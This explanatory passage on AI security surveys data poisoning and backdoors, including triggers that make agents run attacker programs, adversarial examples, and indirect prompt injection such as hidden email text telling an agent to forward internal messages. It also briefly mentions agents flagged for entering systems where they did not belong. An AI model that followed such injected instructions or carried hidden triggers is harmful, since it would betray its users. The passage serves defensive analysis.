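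Published flaws in AI software look similar. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined security advisories on GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code, and sorted them by the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Among advisories that mention language models, the commonest types were old ones:

- command injection, in which a program builds a command from an outsider's text (11 times, and another 9 for the variety that targets the operating system);
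- unsafe loading of untrusted data, the fault behind the malicious model file (9 times);
- code injection, in which an outsider's input ends up as part of the program (8 times).

The study found no weakness specific to language models in how programmers had implemented these systems, and concluded that the pattern matches conventional software security.

That conclusion holds for coding errors, but the method was very unlikely to produce a much different one. A catalogue of coding weaknesses classifies a flaw by what the code does wrong. If a planted sentence leads a language model to write a harmful command and software executes it, the advisory may well record command injection, and the count then leaves out the model's part. A trained model that misreads an altered X-ray would probably never get an advisory, because there is no faulty line of code to report.

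### Do real attackers bother with the model?

The best-known sceptical paper on attacks against models themselves is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues. A gradient here measures how much a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Researchers use gradients to find the smallest change to an input that will fool a model, and computing them directly normally requires access to the model's weights. According to the summary of the Apruzzese paper in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), researchers from industry and universities looked for a real-world attacker who had computed gradients to craft an attack, and could not identify one.

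*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) took the criticism further by reviewing attacks that others had described as "real-world". Most came from ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. In some, academics were testing real products without malice, and others would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. The paper argues that other precautions could have reduced the risk without making the models more resistant.

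*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point about gradients for systems that detect intruders in computer networks, reporting no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade one. Outsiders rarely have the model's weights, and these detectors do not answer their queries. But the paper also says that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. An attacker who evades a detector this way still exploits a weakness in its learned behaviour.

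*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers another response to the objection. An attacker without gradients could make random changes to a file, keep the one that most lowers the detector's malware score, and repeat. This is much the same strategy as the gradient-based attack, but it uses trial and error instead of calculation. The slogan about gradients is therefore best read as evidence about attackers' methods, not about how often they target models.

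Official bodies have treated the threat as more than academic. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) is a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute and its Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body. It describes eleven major types of attack on AI systems and links them to losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The guide establishes that such attacks are possible and what they can damage, but not that they are common.

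### What the incident counts measure

Counts of attacks on AI appear to contradict the sceptics. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites an analysis of 500 adversarial attacks in a dataset based on ATLAS. About 54% targeted the model, 35% the data and only 11% the deployment environment in which the model runs. The paper also mentions a study that documented 89 real-world attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

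These percentages cannot show that attackers prefer models to ordinary software, because they depend on what each collection covers. A collection of adversarial attacks on AI will contain few break-ins through a sales tool, just as a list of coding flaws will contain few altered X-rays. If some entries are research exercises, as the 2023 review found in ATLAS, they show what researchers chose to try rather than what criminals did.

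The AI Incident Database has a different bias. Journalists, users and researchers submit its entries, which include failures that no attacker caused. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) links 320 of its incidents to 47 AI vendors to compare them with the vendors' policies on reporting security problems, but these incidents cannot all be assumed to be attacks. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) classifies individual cases from the database, labelling some "traditional" attacks and others "adversarial". Both kinds occur, but none of these studies shows their true proportions, because none used a representative sample of attacks on AI systems.

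The sceptics are still right that AI products contain many conventional flaws, and an intruder who exploits one may also reach the training data or the weights. For the hospital and its vendor, secure passwords, prompt updates and control over suppliers come first, partly because they also make poisoning and theft harder. Proofs like Claude's could considerably strengthen these conventional defences.

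Ordinary software security has not been shown to be sufficient. The hospital's language model receives referral notes, and the ranking model receives patients' X-rays, through the channels intended for them. Someone who can influence either input could manipulate the model without stealing a password or finding a bug. Even on a fully patched server running proven code, the model would still process a planted sentence or an altered image.

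Such an attack would also be less likely to appear in the statistics. Anthropic's monitoring could flag some of Cathedral's activity because the agents were in systems where they did not belong. But an altered X-ray that is ranked too low on the worklist produces a normal log entry and score, and the hospital may blame the delay on one of the model's known occasional errors.

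## How can an attacker corrupt what a system learns?

An attacker can poison the ranking model's training data or the pre-trained model on which the vendor built it. This can change how the ranking model scores every later X-ray, or only those that carry a mark the attacker has chosen, whereas altering a single X-ray affects only that image's score.

### Why a few records can be enough

Training searches for weights that make the model's average error small. Write w for the weights, n for the number of training records, and ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) for the error on image xᵢ with grade yᵢ. A training step then changes the weights like this:

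w ← w − η · (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the error on one record rises fastest, and η is a small step size. Each record therefore pulls the weights towards values that reproduce its own grade. (In practice, each step uses a small random batch of records.)

Suppose a vendor has 20,000 X-rays, of which 200 have wrong grades. If the mistakes are random, many of their effects on the model cancel out, and the 19,800 correct grades outweigh the rest. But suppose an attacker adds the same small white mark to 200 urgent X-rays and grades them all as routine. These images are only 1% of the collection, but no others have the mark, so the model can reduce its error by learning that the mark means "routine", with little effect on its other scores. If the vendor doubles the collection with clean images, the poisoned share falls to 0.5%, but every marked image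 still has a false grade.

This is a simplified picture, but it shows why the poisoned share of a dataset can be a poor measure of the danger.

### General damage, chosen targets and hidden triggers

The crudest aim is to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this by training pairs of language models, one on clean text and one on partly corrupted text. They compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a poisoned share ε, the relative increase roughly followed a power law:

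Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

For a smooth mathematical model of training, there is a proof that the exponent a is generally 2, so halving the poisoned data would cut the damage to a quarter. In experiments, a was not a whole number and changed with the size of the model and the length of training. A provider therefore cannot safely assume that a share of bad data that did little harm in a small trial will do equally little in a large model. General damage is at least visible, because it lowers accuracy on ordinary test data.

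Targeted poisoning leaves most behaviour unchanged but alters the answers on one task, or about one patient, company or social group. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested it on 12 language models with ten poisoned training examples. When each example mentioned the attacker's chosen name or term five times, the attack succeeded in 57.7% of cases on average, compared with 26.0% when each mentioned it once. In a variant meant to make the models insert years, the examples contained seven different years, but the models produced 39 on average. Searching the output for the seven planted years would therefore have missed most of the effect.

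A backdoor is harder to find, because the model misbehaves only when the trigger is present. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration on a detector for US traffic signs. They added training pictures with a sticker on the sign and a false label. Three versions of the detector, each with a different sticker as its trigger, misread more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. On unmarked signs, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a clean detector, so an ordinary accuracy test would have raised little suspicion. One version also misread a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it.

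### Getting poison into the data

Gu and his co-authors controlled the training, whereas an outsider first has to get false records into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows two ways to do this. One uses expired domains. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to download the images again. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains, and anyone who buys one can choose which images later users download from it. For $60, Carlini and his colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images.

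The other way exploits the schedule on which Wikipedia is copied for reuse. Moderators usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if an attacker edits a page just before it is copied, the false text stays in the copy permanently. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

Getting text onto the web does not guarantee that a model will learn from it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on public web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned. They then replaced comments in saved copies of pages with false text and ran the copies through an openly published data-cleaning process. The text survived extraction from the page in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages then passed all the filters:

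0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on one cleaning process, and the researchers did not test whether live sites would block the posts. They also ruled out advertisements, because their text never appeared in the pages the crawler saved.

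### The 250-document experiment

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of a language model's training text. Under that assumption, an attacker would need more poisoned documents to corrupt a larger model, because larger models train on more text. To test this, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest received over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

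The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The models were meant to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. A rise of 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down.

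With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This matters for products like the hospital's, because a fine-tuning set is small, so a modest number of poisoned records can also be a large share of it. In a related experiment, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) poisoned 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful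 requests. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present.

Souly and colleagues obtained the figure of 250 documents for a simple behaviour, producing gibberish. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

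### Does the poison survive later training?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor through the whole training process. It was meant to make an AI agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then fine-tuned the models on clean data to act as agents that type commands into a computer.

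One trigger was a kind of file path that could appear naturally in a user's request. With it, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the mid-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. Another trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. With that trigger, the largest agent's rate was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and their scores on ordinary tasks were normal.

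Measuring whether an attack succeeds at least once in 32 attempts makes it look more reliable than it is on a single try. For example, an attack with an 8% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 32 independent attempts about 93% of the time. The measure is still relevant because an agent in daily use may encounter the trigger often.

The attack also took far more than 250 documents. A poison rate of 0.1% was roughly 500,000 short documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so they did not directly test whether the required number stays constant as the amount of text grows. But their results show that the number depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

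Clean fine-tuning seems to weaken a slanted opinion more easily than a backdoor. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poison rate of 0.1%, their largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, these figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models kept less of the slant, although they had kept more of the backdoor in the experiment with agents.

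One possible reason is that fine-tuning trains a model to answer many ordinary questions but never includes the trigger, so it corrects the slant without removing the backdoor. That cannot be the whole explanation, because clean fine-tuning can weaken backdoors too. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate in a model with 7 billion weights from 100% to 40%. A backdoor designed to last still worked 80% of the time.

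### A poisoned component

Whoever trains a model has more power over it than someone who can only add records to its training data. A malicious trainer can also change the training settings or edit the weights by hand, and the effects may carry over to every product built on the model.

Gu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive retraining. They retrained the last layers of their backdoored detector for US signs on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting buyer might. The earlier layers, which detect shapes and colours, were unchanged and still contained neurons that responded to the sticker. The new detector correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for one built on a clean model. With the sticker present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean one. When the researchers strengthened the neurons that responded to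 the sticker, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the sticker and to 68.3% on ordinary ones.

The hospital's vendor is in the same position as that buyer. A matching checksum would not reveal a backdoor that the other company, or an intruder in its systems, had trained into the model. The vendor's own tests would probably miss it too, because the test images are unlikely to contain the trigger.

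### When a backdoor is provably undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, ask whether a buyer with unlimited access to a model could always find a backdoor. They consider a malicious trainer who delivers a classifier h with two possible answers, −1 and +1, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

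"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, for every training procedure, a trainer can plant a backdoor that is undetectable to a buyer who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The trainer builds a digital signature check into the model, and the model reverses its answer when the input contains a hidden valid signature. Nobody can forge a signature without the key. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption.

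A stronger theorem covers a buyer who can inspect all the weights and the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which produces classifiers of this form:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, fixes them, and learns only the weights wᵢ from the data. The malicious trainer draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

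The buyer could detect the pattern efficiently only by solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible even for quantum computers, and the theorem assumes they are right. For an input of d numbers, the change affects about dᵋ of them, where ε can be any positive number. With a million numbers and ε = 0.25, it affects about 32, ignoring constant factors.

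The theorem does not show that every backdoor is undetectable. In the theorem, the attacker controls the random numbers used in training, but someone who slips false X-rays into a collection does not control them. The version for a buyer who sees everything covers simple networks with a random first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to networks in which training adjusts all the layers, as is usual today.

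Some undetectable backdoors can still be removed. Averaging a model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of an input can provably cancel the effect of small changes to that input. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, and too much noise makes the model less accurate.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned data. The paper proves that if training on m labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with m such examples can run the same training and obtain a working trigger detector. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In practice, the defender needs representative examples already labelled as containing the trigger or not, and the hospital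 would probably have some only after an attack. The proof also does not cover attackers who craft the training inputs around a secret key.

### Poison that nobody trains on

A false guideline in the hospital's retrieval store can distort the explanations without corrupting the model's weights. It has no effect unless the software retrieves it, so the attacker must write it to match the expected question closely and to lead the model to the wrong answer. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that the *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per question. The damage is easier to repair than that from poisoned training data, because deleting the documents stops further retrieval and the model needs no retraining.

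Article 15(5) describes data poisoning only as an attempt to manipulate the training data set, which does not cover this attack. CEN and CENELEC use a wider definition that includes "poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes", although the scope of their draft standard repeats the Act's narrower wording. The gap should matter little in practice, because the first sentence of Article 15(5) covers attempts to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities in general. A provider would therefore be unwise to leave the retrieval store unprotected.

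### Finding and removing poison

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes defences that act before, during or after training. The most direct defence is to control where the data comes from. Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a checksum for every image in a dataset, so that a picture swapped later no longer matches. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets they studied adopted such checks. However, harmless changes such as resizing also break the match, and a checksum cannot reveal poisoning that happened before it was computed.

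The hospital's vendor knows its three suppliers and can ask a second doctor to regrade a random sample. If 200 of 20,000 grades are false, a sample of 500 should contain about five of them, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1%. If only 20 are false, that chance rises to about 61%.

Filters look for suspicious content in collections too large for people to check. They must be extremely thorough, because an attacker who plants 2,500 documents still gets 250 past a filter that catches 90%. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary technical prose worked much better than imitation conversations, which are easier to filter out. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims, so it would offer limited protection against threats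 such as medical misinformation.

Anomaly detection can also examine how a model represents its training records internally and look for a group that stands apart. Goldwasser and colleagues think such methods would probably expose backdoors planted by data poisoning, but not their own backdoor, which doesn't alter the training data.

Once the vendor has deleted the false records, training the existing model further on clean data is cheaper than starting again but less reliable, because backdoors can survive it. Hu and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee clean data, and recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. Such checks would work less well for the ranking model because its wrong scores look normal.

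### A guarantee by majority vote

One kind of defence provably limits the effect of tampering with training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the data into separate slices, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A fixed hash function assigns each record to a slice based only on its content, so adding or deleting a record changes only one slice, and therefore at most one vote.

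Suppose 100 models judge an X-ray, and 70 vote "urgent" and 30 "routine". After r insertions or deletions, "urgent" has at least 70 − r votes and "routine" at most 30 + r. The result is safe as long as

70 − r > 30 + r, which means r < 20.

After nineteen changes, the majority is still at least 51 to 49. Twenty could produce a tie, which the version in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) breaks in favour of whichever answer comes first in a fixed list. Editing a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the edited record may move to another slice. The guarantee therefore covers up to nine edited X-rays.

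The certificate also covers data that is already poisoned, so if the vendor's data contains up to 19 inserted records, the vote would have been the same without them. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the method also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The certificate shows only that poisoning did not decide the vote, and the vote can still be wrong even if 70 models agree.

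Dividing the training data usually makes the combined system less accurate than one model trained on everything, especially for rare conditions. If the vendor divides its 20,000 X-rays among 100 models, each learns from about 200, and a condition that appears in 150 images would be missing from about 22 slices. Closer votes also give weaker guarantees. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of their test images against more than 500 inserted images for handwritten digits, but against only nine for small colour photographs.

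Later research tries to reduce this burden. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains stronger guarantees with fewer slices by using information from inside the models, but only for attacks that change labels. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certification to models that write text. In one of its tests, an attacker manipulated 10% of the fine-tuning data, and a vote among 20 models reduced the attack's success rate from 35.7% to 1.49%. This result was measured against one known attack, and the certified guarantees are more conservative.

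Training 100 large language models from scratch would cost too much for most providers. The hospital's vendor could afford to fine-tune 100 copies of its image model, but they would all start from the same weights. The certificate would then cover only the X-rays used in fine-tuning, and a backdoor in the original model could change all 100 votes.

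## How can a crafted input make a sound system fail?

Even if the vendor's training data is clean, nobody has tampered with the model it started from, and every checksum matches, someone who can alter an X-ray on its way to the ranking model may still be able to push that patient down the queue. Someone who can add a sentence to a referral note may likewise be able to change what the language model writes about the case.

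The altered X-ray is an adversarial example. The AI Act's wording covers any input designed to make a model make a mistake. CEN and CENELEC define the term more narrowly, as an input with a "small perturbation" that produces significantly different and unwanted behaviour. But their draft standard also covers "model evasion", any attack that changes a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, so it still covers a large sticker across the image.

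Nolte and colleagues note that small changes may be difficult or even impossible for human overseers to detect. In the hospital, a radiologist would probably read the altered X-ray correctly, since it looks almost the same as the original. But they might get to it hours late because the ranking model had put it near the bottom of the list.

### How tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input number (a "feature") by a weight and adds up the results. For an image, the features could be the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1:

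s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each feature by at most ε and wants the score to fall as far as possible. The best strategy is to lower every feature that has a positive weight and raise every feature that has a negative one. Each change then takes ε·|wᵢ| off the score. If m is the average absolute weight, the total drop is

ε · m · n

This derivation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). With 1,000 features, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and a shift of 0.01 in each feature, the score moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.

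Classifiers commonly convert the raw score s into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An X-ray with a raw score of 1.9 would get a final score of 0.87 and go to the top of the worklist. If the raw score drops by 1, to 0.9, the final score falls to 0.71, below the hospital's threshold of 0.8.

Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less, because most of its effects cancel out. If all 1,000 weights have an absolute size of 0.1 and each feature moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or 0.03. A model can therefore work well on grainy images from an old scanner and still fail against an attacker.

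The effect can be drastic even in a very simple model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they shifted each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that most increased the model's error, it misclassified 99%, although people could still read the digits.

### What carries over to deep networks

The score of a deep network is not a weighted sum of its inputs, but over a short distance its slope gives a rough idea of how the output will change. Goodfellow and colleagues used this for what they called the fast gradient sign method. It takes the gradient of the model's error J with respect to the pixels, instead of the weights, and moves every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

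η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

With ε = 0.25, this made a small neural network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the answers was 97.6%. The method also changed how GoogLeNet, a much larger image classifier, labelled a photograph, using an ε of only 0.007, equivalent to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable to crafted inputs because they are too linear. Designers build them largely from linear parts, which are easier to train. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and apply an exact linear formula within each one, so this explanation assumes that an image and its altered version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation and found that the two lie in different regions, and that a path in the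 attack's direction is less linear than a path in a random direction.

That result undermines the linear explanation of deep networks but not the attack, which works as long as the slope points in roughly the right direction. The arithmetic of the linear model proves that small changes can be enough when there are many features, but it cannot predict how small a change will fool a particular X-ray model, so the vendor has to test that.

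Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training example while giving different outputs for different examples. A deep network can represent a function that does both, but ordinary training does not reward it for learning one.

### With the weights, with queries, or with neither

An attacker who has the weights, for instance by stealing them, can compute the gradient for every pixel in one pass through the network.

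Without the weights, an attacker who can submit images and see exact scores can estimate the gradient. The attacker makes pixel i slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and compares the two scores:

slopeᵢ ≈ [f(x + h in pixel i) − f(x − h in pixel i)] / 2h

This takes two queries per feature, or 2,000 for the linear model above and two million for an image of a million pixels. Attackers can use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once in random patterns, or by trial and error, as in the attack on a malware detector described earlier. If the system reveals only "top of the list" or "routine", the attack generally needs more queries because each answer gives less information. Limiting queries, hiding exact scores and watching for long runs of near-identical images make such an attack harder.

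None of these precautions stops an attacker who prepares the attack without querying the system. That attacker can train a substitute model on publicly available chest X-rays, craft an altered image against it and send only the finished image to the hospital. The attack may work because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others.

The linear model shows why. Suppose the real weights and the substitute's weights all have the same absolute size m, and a share q of them agree in sign. The attacker changes each feature according to the substitute's signs, so the changes help where the signs agree and backfire where they do not. The effect on the real model is

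ε · m · n · (2q − 1)

The attack keeps half its strength if the signs agree for 75% of the features, and has no effect if they agree for 50%, as they would by chance. When two models have learned the same task from similar data, the signs will usually agree more often than chance, because similar patterns help both models predict the labels.

How often adversarial examples transfer between two networks also depends on which network they were crafted against. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one they trained to resist attacks. Examples crafted against the ordinary network fooled the resistant one 19.6% of the time, while those crafted against the resistant network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

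The hospital's vendor has a particular reason to worry about transfer because it fine-tuned another company's model. If that original model is public, an attacker can use it as a substitute that shares much of the product's structure and perhaps many of its weights. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret is still worthwhile, but it is a limited defence. In the draft standard's clause on adversarial testing, CEN and CENELEC rightly give assumptions about the attacker's knowledge a separate heading, because a model may look secure against an attacker with 100 queries and fail against one with a good substitute.

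### Training on the attacks

The most direct defence is to show the model attacks during training. In adversarial training, the vendor takes an X-ray from the training set, computes a change that would make the current model misread it, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right grade anyway. It keeps doing this as the weights change, because an attack on yesterday's model may not work on today's. In symbols, training looks for weights w that minimise

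the average over the training data of max ℓ(w; x + δ, y), where no entry of δ exceeds ε.

The maximum is the attacker's best move, and the training procedure tries to make even that move harmless.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network on ordinary and altered images, weighted equally. The share of altered digits that fooled it fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also trained networks on images with random noise of the same size, but the attack still fooled these 86.2% and 90.4% of the time. Random noise rarely comes close to the worst-case alteration, so the model learns little from it.

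The improved network still had an average confidence of 81.4% when an attack fooled it, so a hospital could not rely on low confidence to pick out the altered X-rays.

These figures from 2014 measure resistance to an attack that takes a single calculated step. Later researchers used attacks that take many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each, and found that networks trained only on one-step attacks often failed against them. Adversarial training now generally uses many-step attacks, which require a lot of computation, and it often reduces accuracy on ordinary images. It also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. An X-ray model trained to tolerate slightly altered pixels may still misclassify a rotated image.

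A good test result after adversarial training only means that the attacks in the test failed. Adaptive attackers, who know a defence and design their attack around it, defeat many defences that pass tests with a fixed set of attacks.

### A radius within which no attack works

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that does not depend on the attack used. The vendor makes many copies of an X-ray, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and reports the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Goldwasser and colleagues used the same idea to show that noise can cancel some backdoors.

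For two possible answers, such as "urgent" and "routine", let p be the probability that the model gives the more common answer on a noisy copy. That answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the image by less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a share p of the area under the bell curve lies below Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

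The formula comes from the worst case. Of all the models that answer "urgent" on a share p of the noisy copies, the easiest to fool is one whose boundary between the two answers is a flat surface at right angles to the direction of the attack. For a share p of the noisy copies to fall on the "urgent" side, that surface must be σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. Moving the image that far puts it on the surface, where the noisy copies split evenly between the two answers. Any smaller move leaves "urgent" with a majority.

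The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers changing one pixel from black to white, a distance of 1. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a million pixels, the guarantee covers only about 0.001 per pixel, less than a third of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image, so an attack that nobody can see may well lie outside the radius.

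More noise does not always enlarge the radius. If the vendor doubles σ to 1 and the noise hides so much detail that p falls to 0.8, the radius shrinks to 0.84. Training the model on noisy images helps keep p high. The vendor also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so it can be highly confident of the radius but not certain. Running the model hundreds or thousands of times per X-ray also slows down the ranking.

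### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

Neither defence is easy to apply to the hospital's language model. The effect of planting a sentence in a referral note depends on what the sentence means, and the addition is not a small numerical change to the note.

CEN and CENELEC distinguish two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker gives the system instructions as input, for example by typing them into a chat. In an indirect injection, the attacker embeds the instructions in data that the system will process later, such as a document or a web page. The hospital's software has no chat window, so an attacker would probably have to put the instructions in a referral note or the retrieval store.

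An attacker can use indirect injection to reach many victims with little effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text instructing an AI agent to forward a month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing whose agent will read it. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an injection could extract data without any action by the user.

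Article 15(5) does not name prompt injection, but an injected instruction arguably falls within its category of inputs designed to make the model err. The article's general first sentence covers prompt injection either way, and also covers a poisoned retrieval store. Nolte and colleagues take a similar view of "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safety limits, and place them closer to cybersecurity than to robustness.

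The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its view of the problem in December 2025. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, warned developers against treating prompt injection like the database attack described earlier. A database engine can keep commands and text apart, but a language model does a single thing with all its text, which is to predict the next token:

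P(next token | system prompt, referral note, everything written so far)

Developers can put markers around the referral note and train the model to treat the text between them only as data. But the markers are tokens too, and they influence the prediction in the same way as the rest of the text. The model has learned only a tendency to treat the marked text as data, and a well-chosen sentence can outweigh that tendency.

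David C therefore thinks programmers will probably never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent the database attack. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and less damaging. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

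### Training, filters and limited powers

Developers can train a model to prioritize its real instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. This lowers the chance that any single attack works and requires no change to the software around the model. But this defence still relies on the model, which is the component the attacker is trying to mislead.

Filters inspect text before the model acts on it. Lists of forbidden phrases are weak because, as David C notes, an attack can be reworded in endless ways. More capable filters use a trained classifier. Anthropic runs such classifiers, which it calls probes, on the results an agent gets from its tools. In Claude Code, its programming agent, another classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions by default. An attack then has to get past both classifiers, which is better than a single check, though both are learned models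 and can make mistakes.

The alternative is to assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed and to limit what the system can then do. David C recommends safeguards that do not rely on a language model, designed so that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions drop to what that person is allowed to do. For example, an agent should not be able to use powerful tools while it reads emails from strangers.

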